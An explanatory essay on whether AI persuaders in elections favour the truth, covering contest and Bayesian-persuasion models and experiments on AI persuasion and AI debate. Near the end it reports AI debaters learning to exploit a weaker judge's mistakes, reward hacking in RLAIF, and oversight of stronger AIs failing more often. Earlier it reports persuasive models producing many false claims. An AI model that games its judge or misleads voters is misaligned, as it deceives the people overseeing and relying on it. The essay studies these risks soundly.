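If fewer than 1% of people accept an invitation, even a very rich campaign cannot use AI conversations to reach most of the electorate. Below that limit, however, scarce attention makes money more important because it raises the price of each conversation. If the price rose from 10 pence to £3, slightly more than Chen and colleagues' highest figure, a campaign with £20,000 could afford about 6,700 conversations, instead of two with each of the 100,000 voters. A rival with £200,000 could afford about 67,000. If enough voters agreed to talk, the gap in reach would be 60 percentage points. Competition could raise the price further, since online advertising tends to cost more as a major election approaches and several campaigns want the same space.

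Attention may not stay so expensive. The main chatbots already had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, and nobody has to pay those users to start a conversation. That helps the companies that run the chatbots more than it helps a campaign that has to find its own listeners.

A richer campaign might also gain less from each additional conversation with the same voter. Suppose one side can afford two conversations per voter and the other can afford twenty, and each conversation has half the effect of the one before. Two conversations then have 1.5 times the effect of the first, and twenty have just under twice its effect, so ten times the money buys only a third more persuasion. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its persuasive effect (*r* = 1), these diminishing returns reduce the richer side's chance from 91% to 57%. But if it is proportional to the tenth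 power of that effect (*r* = 10), the richer side still wins about 95% of the time, because a small advantage in persuasion is then usually enough to win.

Nobody yet knows how quickly the effect of AI conversations falls with repetition. Evidence from television advertising gives little support to the reply that diminishing returns limit the better-resourced side's advantage. Spenkuch and Toniatti found roughly constant returns over the amounts of advertising that voters saw. In the larger set of American races, returns fell only at very high levels of advertising, where candidates rarely had much of an advantage because rivals usually matched each other's advertising.

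### Whether cheap AI helps the weaker side

Lower prices alone don't close a gap in resources, because the contest formula depends only on the ratio between the two campaigns' efforts. They help a poorer campaign only if its rival has little left to buy. Cheap AI might do more to reduce differences in skill. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which AI models tried to move a voter towards a randomly chosen position. Two fairly small models, QwQ-32b and Qwen3-32b, were among the best performers, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If that held for real elections, a campaign that couldn't afford the most advanced model might lose little by using a smaller one. But the voter in the test was another AI, so the result may not apply to people.

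Cheap tools can let a small player match the volume of a much larger one. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on internet regulation in 2017, broadband companies orchestrated millions of fraudulent comments against regulation, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions of his own in favour. Schneier and Sanders (2026) use this case in *Is AI Good for Democracy?* to introduce what they see as an AI arms race between citizens and governments. They expect any advantage to be temporary, because the other side can adopt the same technology.

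A temporary advantage matters more in an election because everyone votes by a fixed date. A campaign that is ahead for only the last three weeks can win. Schneier and Sanders also argue that AI companies profit whichever side is ahead. This fits Tullock's model, in which two equal campaigns spend more as effort becomes more decisive, while their chances of winning stay the same.

### Whether money measures support

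A candidate with more supporters can usually raise more money, so it may not be unfair if that candidate can also persuade more people. If donations reflected support accurately, a high value of *r* might even be desirable, because a candidate with 55% support is supposed to win the election, not just have a 55% chance of winning.

But some supporters can afford to give more than others, so the less popular candidate can raise more money. Suppose that 55,000 people support Brandt and give £5 each, while 45,000 support Adler and give £10 each. Brandt's campaign has £275,000 and Adler's has £450,000. If money decides the contest, Adler's chance of winning is 62% when *r* is 1, 81% when it is 3, and over 99% when it is 10, even though most people initially preferred Brandt. American law further weakens the link between money and support by allowing outside groups known as super PACs to accept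 donations of any size. Spenkuch and Toniatti think their findings reinforce existing concerns about very rich donors' influence on elections.

Donations are also a poor measure of support if the persuaders raise them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' charity experiment, AI increased donations by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. A campaign could use a slightly better persuader to raise more money, then spend it on reaching more voters and potential donors. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite the economist Joseph Stiglitz's similar argument that wealth brings political power, which brings more wealth. Their model doesn't specify how campaigns get their resources, so it doesn't predict how far this cycle would go. But a campaign that had better AI for only a few weeks could still have more money on polling day, even if its rival's AI had caught up long before.

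## What formal models say about rival persuaders and the truth

In Tullock's contest formula, two campaigns that put in equal effort have equal chances, regardless of which candidate is better. Truth has an advantage only if it affects what the campaigns can show voters or how voters respond. Economists study this with models in which persuaders choose what to reveal to a listener, who then makes a decision. In some of these models, two opposed persuaders together reveal the whole truth, while in others they leave the listener no better informed than before.

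### One persuader who never lies

The standard model of a single persuader comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must report all the results, and the judge knows how he chose to investigate.

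With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that always finds the truth, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does better with a test that makes mistakes in only one direction. For every 100 defendants, it works like this:

1. The test flags all 30 guilty defendants.
2. It also flags three-sevenths of the 70 innocent ones, which is another 30.
3. The judge knows that half of the 60 flagged defendants are guilty. That just meets her standard, so she convicts all 60.
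4. She knows that the other 40 are innocent and acquits them.

No investigation could produce more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty and there are only 30 guilty defendants.

The judge decides 70 cases correctly, since she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. Although she reasoned perfectly and the prosecutor never lied, his investigation got him twice as many convictions as the full truth would have, and it didn't help her decide any more cases correctly.

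Fact-checking would therefore not be enough to protect voters from a single superhuman persuader. A campaign could commission a study that is certain to find benefits if its policy has any, and fairly likely to find some even if it has none. Its AI could then report the results accurately.

The prosecutor's advantage depends on how sure the judge needs to be. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, he could get at most 33 convictions (30/0.9). Voters who pick whichever candidate is more likely to be better use a 50% standard, so they are more exposed to this kind of persuasion than a jury that must be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

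### Adding an opponent

Now suppose a defence lawyer, who wants as few convictions as possible, can run any further test. Each lawyer can add to what the judge knows, but neither can remove what the other has revealed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) show in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* that this is the main reason competition tends to increase information in such models.

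Suppose the lawyers take turns. The prosecutor's test has flagged 60 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. The defence runs a test that proves one of them guilty and reveals nothing about the rest. That leaves 29 guilty defendants among the other 59, just under half, so the judge acquits all 59, and convictions fall from 60 to 1. The prosecutor replies with a test that proves one of the 59 innocent. Now 29 of the remaining 58 are guilty, exactly half, so the judge convicts all 58. Each reply settles one more case, and the lawyers stop only when no doubtful cases remain. The judge then convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the 70 innocent ones.

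The result is the same if both lawyers choose their tests at the same time. Suppose the tests left the judge unsure about some defendants. If she would convict them, the defence could gain by adding a test, and if she would acquit them, the prosecutor could. So she is not left unsure about anyone in equilibrium, where neither lawyer can do better by changing only their own choice. Neither lawyer aims for this result, since the prosecutor would prefer 60 convictions and the defence would prefer none.

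### When competition brings out the truth

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a related result in 1986 about persuaders who can withhold facts but not falsify them. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, the whole truth comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one persuader wants people to know it. Two candidates come close to meeting this condition, but neither has reason to reveal facts that damage both equally. Those facts wouldn't affect a voter's choice between the two, but they might have led her to support a third candidate or stay at home.

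Competition doesn't always help. In *Competition in persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any patient, and each company can either reveal whom its own drug works for or reveal nothing. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug seems better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them.

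If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients, because the cautious half buy nothing. If only one company reveals everything, it sells to just the 20% for whom its drug works, while its rival sells to the remaining patients who always buy something, who make up 40% of the total. If both reveal everything, each sells to 34%. The companies and the patients would all be better off if both companies revealed everything. But each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the two companies merged, patients would learn more.

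The problem disappears if each company can also test the other's drug, since each then wants to expose the other's failures. Gentzkow and Kamenica show more generally that competing persuaders are guaranteed not to reveal less than colluding ones only if each persuader, whatever the others have revealed, could alone reveal as much as all of them together. Even then, people might learn different things rather than more. Gentzkow and Kamenica note in a presentation of the result that the guarantee also fails if persuaders choose their strategies at random.

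This is an argument for letting election campaigns attack each other. Brandt's campaign can read the auditor's report as easily as Adler's can, so it can reveal what Adler would rather hide. If both campaigns agreed to discuss only their own policies, or if the companies supplying their AI stopped it from criticising candidates, the campaigns would be in the same position as the drug companies. Adding candidates would help only gradually. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), where each persuader can reveal only the quality of its own proposal, disclosure increases with the number of persuaders but becomes complete only as that number grows without limit.

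The strongest result concerns persuaders with exactly opposite interests. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2022) study rivals who commission separate studies, so that neither can design its study around the other's findings. If either side can reveal everything, neither will accept a worse result than the truth would give it. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor can guarantee at least 30 convictions by revealing everything, and the defence can guarantee at most 30 in the same way, so the number must be exactly 30. Ravindran and Cui show that any remaining doubt would let one side do better than it would by revealing everything, so in nearly all such contests the listener learns enough to make the best choice.

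In the model, two politicians compete for one voter's vote. The voter learns which of them is better for her, though not necessarily by how much. Her vote is informed by the standards for intact judgment, even though neither politician cares whether it is. But the result fails if each side can do only a few kinds of research, and competition can then reduce how much the listener learns. A version of the result still holds if each side has a single type of study that it can repeat as often as it likes, as when companies can choose only how many patients to include in a clinical trial.

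### What happened in the laboratory

Real campaigns can respond to each other, so a persuader may withhold something it would like people to know because it expects a rival's reply to leave it worse off. *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion* (Wu 2021) studies persuaders who take turns, each seeing what the earlier ones revealed. When two persuaders have directly opposed interests, there is always an equilibrium in which the truth comes out. There is also always an equilibrium in which at most one persuader reveals anything.

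Wu and Ye (2021) tested this with people in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*. With only one persuader, participants behaved much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predicted. The persuader chose noisy evidence, like the prosecutor's unreliable test, and the listener acted on it. When a second persuader could respond in public, the two together revealed more, and the first used noisy evidence less often. Listeners used what both sides revealed and earned more money as a result.

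However, competition did not reveal the whole truth, even though the theory had suggested it could. Wu and Ye explain the gap with a model in which people usually choose the best option but sometimes make mistakes, and make serious mistakes less often. Superhuman persuaders might make fewer strategic mistakes than these participants did, which would bring the result closer to full information. But better strategy would help voters only if the other conditions also held, and the most doubtful of those are about the listener.

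Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that the person being persuaded sees everything both sides reveal and can process it without effort. This means no persuader can hide another's evidence among useless messages, so the worst it can do is reveal nothing. But a campaign could have its AI bury a damaging fact under dozens of other claims. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that evidence costs nothing to produce. If it is expensive, even persuaders who would all benefit from informing the public may leave the work to each other.

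### When voters choose the explanation that fits best

In all of these models, the listener knows what the evidence means. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) considers the opposite problem, in which everybody already has the facts and persuaders compete to explain them. The listener adopts whichever explanation makes the known facts most likely, given what she already believed. She doesn't come up with explanations herself, and she doesn't take into account that the persuaders chose theirs after seeing the facts.

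In one example, an investor is evaluating an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The entrepreneur's chance of success has been the same all along, so all five companies count, and the next one has an estimated 57% chance. A persuader falsely tells the investor that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. This raises the estimate to 80%. The false story is more convincing than the true one because it makes the full record about five times as likely.

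To see the effect of competition, suppose that Adler, who used to run the city's buses, is standing for election. Everyone knows that passenger numbers rose in his final year. Before taking that into account, a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that he is a good manager, and will vote for him only if that chance exceeds 50%. In reality, passenger numbers rise in 75% of years under a good manager and 25% under a bad one, so the overall chance of a rise was 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 45%. The voter should now think that Adler is 67% likely to be a good manager (0.30/0.45), and vote for him.

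| Explanation of the rise | How likely it makes the rise | Chance that Adler is a good manager |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 45% | 67% |
| A good manager always gets a rise, and a bad one rarely does (1 year in 12) | 45% | 89% |
| Only a bad manager gets a rise, by making promises that the city can't afford | 60% | 0% |
| Numbers would have risen whoever was in charge | 100% | 40% |

If a campaign only has to match the truth, Adler's can use the second explanation to bring the voter to 89%, and Brandt's can use the third to bring her to 0%. But when both campaigns are talking to her, each has to offer an explanation that fits better than the other's, and a better fit leaves less room to change her mind. For example, an explanation that moves her from 40% to 80% can make the rise at most 50% likely (0.4/0.8), and one that makes the rise certain cannot move her at all.

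The contest ends with the explanation that passenger numbers were bound to rise. Brandt's campaign gains by offering it whenever the voter's estimate is above 40%, and Adler's gains by offering it whenever her estimate is below 40%. No other explanation can beat it. She ends at 40%, where she started, and votes for Brandt. Her vote is independent but uninformed, because the facts should have led her to vote for Adler.

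A neutral expert wouldn't solve this by telling the voter the truth, because the true explanation makes the rise only 45% likely. The expert would do better to claim, falsely, that good managers always get a rise and bad ones get one a third of the time. The voter would then correctly conclude that the manager is 67% likely to be good, and the rise would seem 60% likely. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that a climate scientist may be at a similar disadvantage if she feels obliged to mention that some short-term changes in temperature are probably noise.

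They also apply their model to Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom. The jury learns the truth when the lawyers compete over what evidence to reveal. If they compete instead over what the evidence means, the jury reaches the verdict it would have reached without hearing any evidence open to interpretation, no matter how much of that evidence is found. The lawyers and their aims are the same in both cases, so whether competition favors the truth depends on how the listener reasons.

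This result is strongest when people are willing to consider any explanation. If they will consider only some, competition weakens the effect of the evidence without removing it. Facts that have only one plausible meaning keep their full effect. Ruth's bus route is either on the auditor's list of closures or it isn't, and a campaign would struggle to explain that away. But a highly skilled persuader can probably make more explanations seem worth considering, which would bring voters closer to considering any explanation.

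Being suspicious of biased persuaders doesn't necessarily help. If listeners expect explanations from people with an obvious interest in the outcome to fit the evidence better, they become less responsive to all evidence, including good evidence. Speaking first may help one side. If the prosecutor's explanation has time to sink in before the defence replies, it can change the jury's initial beliefs so much that no later explanation will reverse the change. A campaign whose AI reached voters within an hour of a news story might gain a similar advantage over one that took a week.

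### Why private conversations make this worse

A persuader who has to give everyone the same explanation often cannot convince them all. Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with a broker who wants two investors, Pat and Oscar, to buy into a fund that has recently had high returns. Pat initially gives the fund a 20% chance of being good, and Oscar gives it 40%. Each will invest only if his estimate rises above 50%. Pat finds the high returns surprising, so he is open to new explanations, but Oscar already has an explanation that fits them fairly well.

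In separate conversations, the broker can raise Pat's estimate to 57% and Oscar's to about 63%, and both invest. In public, any explanation that fits well enough to win over Oscar raises Pat's estimate to only 38%. If Pat had started at 25%, he would have invested without any persuasion, and the public explanation that won over Oscar would have put him off. Public argument therefore limits persuaders, because an explanation that convinces one person can dissuade another.

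AI conversations remove this limit, since a campaign can give each voter a different explanation, and few people will notice if the explanations contradict each other. In the model, this tailoring makes no difference to a voter who hears each campaign's best explanation, because "it was bound to happen" fits events equally well whatever she believed before. The danger is greatest for voters who hear only one side. Tailoring has added little to AI's effect in experiments so far, so its practical advantage may be small, but rivals still couldn't respond to explanations hidden from them.

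### Better-informed voters who disagree more

Competition can lead to worse decisions even when everyone is honest and reasons correctly. In *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2021), news companies with no political aims sell information about a proposed policy. Some aspects of the policy matter to everyone in the same way, such as whether a healthcare reform improves the quality of treatment, while others divide people, such as how much it redistributes. Each company can cover only so much. With little competition, companies concentrate on what everyone cares about, but as competition increases, they specialise in what particular groups want to know.

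A simplified version shows why this can be harmful. Suppose a plan to reorganise a city's buses is equally likely to be well designed, which would make every resident £100 better off, or badly designed, which would make every resident £100 worse off. The plan will also move services from one half of the city to the other, and each half is equally likely to gain them. Residents of the half that gains services will be £120 better off, and residents of the other half £120 worse off. Each person can learn either whether the plan is well designed or which half gains services, but not both. The plan's chance of going ahead equals the share of people who vote for it.

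If everyone learns about the design, the city adopts good plans and rejects bad ones, and residents gain £50 each on average. But the direction matters slightly more to each individual, so in a competitive market people will learn about that instead. Half the city then votes for each plan and half against it. Good and bad plans are equally likely to go ahead, so each resident's average gain falls to zero, even though she chose the information most useful for her own vote.

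Perego and Yuksel find the same pattern in their full model. Competition makes individuals better informed and lowers the price of information, but it increases disagreement, and in a large enough society it leaves everyone worse off. They point out that most earlier research found competition beneficial when the information came from partisans. Campaigns are partisans, so Perego and Yuksel's result doesn't apply to them directly. It better fits companies that sell general AI assistants, since an assistant can tell each user about the part of a policy that affects her. A campaign's AI could produce a similar effect if it talked to each voter only about her own concerns.

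### Several biased advisers instead of one good one

Voters who can consult several AI systems may not need any of them to be impartial. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when a person who consults several AI advisers with different aims does nearly as well as she would with one that fully shared hers. Their answer assumes that some weighted average of the advisers' aims matches hers, even if no single adviser's aims come close.

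Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system wants patients to get good treatment but also wants the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. If every company has a system, the average of their commercial biases is the same whichever drug she chooses, so only the shared concern for patients affects how the average ranks treatments. Their main argument goes as follows:

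1. Any one of the advisers could switch to behaving as a perfect adviser would, and the doctor would then make the best choice. The result would be the same whichever adviser switched.
2. In equilibrium, no adviser would gain by switching.
3. If none of them would gain, the weighted average of their aims wouldn't improve either.
4. That average matches the doctor's own aims, so she wouldn't gain from the switch. She must already be doing as well as she would with a perfect adviser.

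If the match is off by at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfect adviser. This version assumes that a perfect adviser could lead her to the best choice. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result without that assumption for users who test all the systems first and then rely on the best one.

Two campaigns that want only votes don't meet the condition. Adler's system tries to get Ruth to vote for Adler whatever the facts are, and Brandt's does the same for Brandt. Any average of these aims depends only on how she votes, not on which candidate would be better for her. Even the average closest to her interests is off by 0.5, so she could do up to 1 worse than with a perfect adviser, which is the whole scale and therefore no guarantee. If both systems also gave a little weight to Ruth's interests, their opposing aims could cancel out and leave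 that shared one. Otherwise, she would have to rely on the results about directly opposed persuaders, which don't require either system to aim at her interests.

Voters could meet the condition more easily by consulting general AI assistants from several companies. Collina and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion surveys with real people's and found that, across many questions, a mixture of models could match a person's opinions more closely than any single model could. But a mixture cannot correct a bias that all the models share. If every AI company opposed a tax on AI, for example, no average of their aims would be neutral between a candidate who proposed the tax and one who rejected it.

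The user in this model also knows how each adviser behaves before she consults it. People can partly learn this about an assistant they use every day, but a campaign's persuader may exist for only a few months, and most voters would talk to it once or twice.

### Which assumptions an election meets

| Assumption | What can happen without it | Does an election meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The persuaders want opposite results | They may all hide the same facts | Mostly, if there are two candidates |
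| Each side can reveal whatever the other could | Competition can reduce information | For public records, but not for private plans |
| Nobody can fake evidence | Evidence may stop reflecting the truth | No |
| Evidence costs nothing to produce | Each side may leave the work to others | Nearly, for existing records, but not for new research |
| Voters know how each side chose its evidence | They can't allow for the selection | Rarely |
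| Voters see and absorb everything both sides reveal | One side can bury the other's evidence, or never answer it | No, especially in private conversations |
| Voters interpret the evidence correctly | They may end up where they started | Only when the facts have one plausible meaning |
| Voters learn about the things that affect everyone | Better-informed voters can make worse collective decisions | Only partly |
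| Some average of the advisers' aims matches the voter's | Several biased advisers may be no better than one | Not for campaigns that want only votes, but possibly for general AI assistants |

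## Experiments on whether the true side wins when both advocates are strong

Each formal model assumes a listener who reasons in a particular way, so experiments are needed to show whether real people side with the truth. Researchers hold an AI debate on a question with a known answer and count how many people choose correctly. To measure the effect of having an opponent, they compare the result with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and nobody replies.

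A consultancy resembles a voter's conversation with only one campaign. Studies of single persuaders indicate roughly what an opponent would have to correct.

### What makes a single AI more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which Stafford discussed, is the largest of these studies. In it, 76,977 British adults talked for an average of nine minutes to AI models that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Talking to a model changed attitudes 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

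The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. Facts and evidence worked best, as Stafford noted. Telling a model to concentrate on them moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, did worse than the plain instruction. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only about 0.4 points.

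Training could add more. The most successful method had three steps:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone.
2. They used these to train a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how much the person would change their mind.
3. In new conversations, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one that it predicted would work best.

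This made open models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It raised a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. By comparison, the study estimates that using ten times as much computing power to build a model adds about 1.6 points.

### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, assessed 466,769 claims from these conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Several other changes also had different effects on persuasion and accuracy.

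| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the reply with the highest predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training open models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to invent information | No clear change | −2.5 |

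The false claims are probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. The models and instructions that produced the most claims also tended to produce a larger share of false ones. In the most persuasive combinations, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were false, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study. A listener would therefore hear about 6.6 false claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 true ones instead of 4.7.

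Two campaigns that each chose the most persuasive system could therefore fill an election with false claims without either deciding to lie. Each would also have many of the other's false claims to expose. But the study cannot show whether a campaign whose position the facts supported would have an advantage, because it checked the accuracy of individual claims and not of the positions they were used to argue for, and many political positions are neither true nor false.

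### One persuader and a question with a right answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used questions with right answers. In its main experiment, 888 people earned money for accuracy on a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

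| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for the correct answer, and lowered it more when it argued for an incorrect one. Someone who heard it do both equally often would get about 68.8% right, slightly less than with no help. Human persuaders raised and lowered accuracy by equal amounts. So replacing them with a stronger AI didn't make people more accurate overall.

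The larger loss doesn't prove that the wrong answers were easier to argue for, since more people start with the right answer than with the wrong one. For every 100 people, Claude corrected about 12 of the 30 who would have been wrong (41%) and misled about 15 of the 70 who would have been right (22%), which looks like a large advantage for truth.

However, that comparison may be too favourable to the truth. People would also get 70% right if 40% of them knew the answer and the rest guessed. The guessers would split evenly between right and wrong answers. If Claude could sway only them, it had about 30 people to win over in each direction, and it persuaded slightly more of them to switch to the wrong answer.

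In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, accuracy was 75.3% without the AI's arguments, 83.6% when the AI argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

People did become more cautious during the quiz. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, but this lead shrank by about a point with each question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. This partly supports Stafford's expectation that people will stop trusting models that lie to them. But these people already knew enough to catch the mistake, and voters may know too little about a policy to do the same.

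### The first debate experiments

Carro and colleagues summarise the earlier research on debate in their 2026 paper. In 2022, the first experiments showed that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer difficult questions about a text they couldn't read in full. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got similar results with AI debaters and found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

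In these later experiments, the debaters could tell the judge things she couldn't learn any other way. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed this advantage for some questions and found that AI judges then did not consistently do better after a debate than when they answered directly. Carro and colleagues report that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

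Campaigns often know things that voters don't. If both campaigns have read the auditor's report and Ruth hasn't, she is in much the same position as Khan's judges. But some of the experiments with hidden texts let debaters support their arguments with verified quotations, whereas nobody verifies what a campaign's AI quotes to her.

### Debates about COVID-19

Judges in those experiments had little reason to care which answer was right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 because people already had strong opinions about them. The judges were 34 Americans with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. They decided whether a claim was true, spent about 11 minutes in a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o, and then decided again. The AI had scientific sources to cite, and the judges could ask it questions.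 There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate while improving sceptics' accuracy by 5 points.

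Rahman and colleagues' detailed results imply that judges in the consultancies, who heard only one consultant, were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges who heard a debate were right 70% of the time, which is worse than with a single honest adviser but much better than with a single dishonest one. A voter who can't tell which kind of adviser she has does better by hearing both, since relying on one at random would leave her right about 60% of the time.

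Even a single consultant was more persuasive when arguing for the truth. When it disagreed with a judge's initial answer, it changed the judge's mind 75% of the time if that answer was wrong and 51% of the time if it was right.

Mainstream judges also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often in debate, doing so in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Judges were overconfident after both kinds of session, but less so after debate.

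### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested debate on scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. In one debate, one copy argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other argued that it had only funded research into them before giving up.

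The paper reports five experiments with 507 people in total, but the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only the 92 who answered the same question before and after a debate. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way.

With so few judges, a final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The direction of the switches is stronger evidence that truth had an advantage. Of the 23 judges who switched, 19 moved to the right answer. Random switching would also have produced more corrections than errors, since more judges started out wrong than right, but it would have moved only about 13 or 14 of them to the right answer.

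Consultancy, in which a person talks to a single AI, didn't make people more accurate. Of 80 participants, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, more than it rose after debate. A voter who hears only one side may therefore feel well informed without being any more accurate.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question that the debate hadn't covered. People answered 50.6% of questions correctly before the debate and 58.4% of the related ones correctly afterwards, but the second figure could also be due to guessing. The experiment was too small to show whether people had learned something general about the subject.

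Elections combine many people's judgments, which might cancel out some of their errors. To test this, the researchers grouped answers from people who had seen the same debate into sets of three. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the latter figure to 65.3%. In a separate experiment, the judges discussed the debate before giving a final answer, and accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

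### Where wrong positions seemed more persuasive

The paper's abstract also suggests, based on evidence from AI judges, that incorrect positions could be more persuasive than correct ones. This would be a serious problem for the truth argument if it were also true of human judges.

In one experiment, panels of AI judges received a true or false belief about a subject, saw a debate, and then discussed it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who disagreed with the majority gave up right answers 25.8% of the time and wrong answers 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where such judges gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and wrong answers 25.8% of the time.

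These judges were also persuading each other after the debate ended, so the result is weak evidence of which debater was more convincing. Carro and colleagues also offer the explanation that the judges with false beliefs may have committed to them more strongly. Human judges moved towards the truth much more often than away from it.

Among AI judges without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it heard both sides, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. If voters ask a weak assistant to judge between two campaigns, it could therefore do worse after hearing both sides than if it had heard neither.

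### Whether more skilled debaters help the truth

Neither Rahman's nor Carro's experiments gave the debaters special training in persuasion, so the results don't show what *q*, the probability that a true case beats a false one, would be with superhuman persuaders on both sides.

Khan's experiments suggest that the true side would win more often when both advocates are strong, since judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Carro and colleagues cite two later training experiments with less clear results. In one, debaters practised against copies of themselves, and judges became more accurate. In the other, training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect training to teach debaters such exploitation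 unless designers restrict what they can do.

The gap in ability between the debaters and the judge also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites research by Joshua Engels and colleagues on four games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one. Oversight succeeded more often in debate than in the other three games, but it succeeded less often in all four as the stronger AI improved. Voters are unlikely to improve as quickly as AI, so even two perfectly matched persuaders could become harder for them to judge.

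Khan's result and Engels's can both be right. Better debaters may help the judge by finding more of their opponents' errors, but only while she can follow the argument. Carro and colleagues see signs of such a pattern among AI judges. Debate helped neither the weakest judges nor Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn much from them. They didn't deliberately vary the gap in ability between judges and debaters, so they treat this explanation as tentative.

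### From a debate to an election

Both experiments with human judges suggest that truth has some advantage when two equally capable AIs argue in front of the same person. But judges were still wrong in 30% of Rahman's debates and 42% of Carro's, even though the debates were about simple factual questions with two possible answers.

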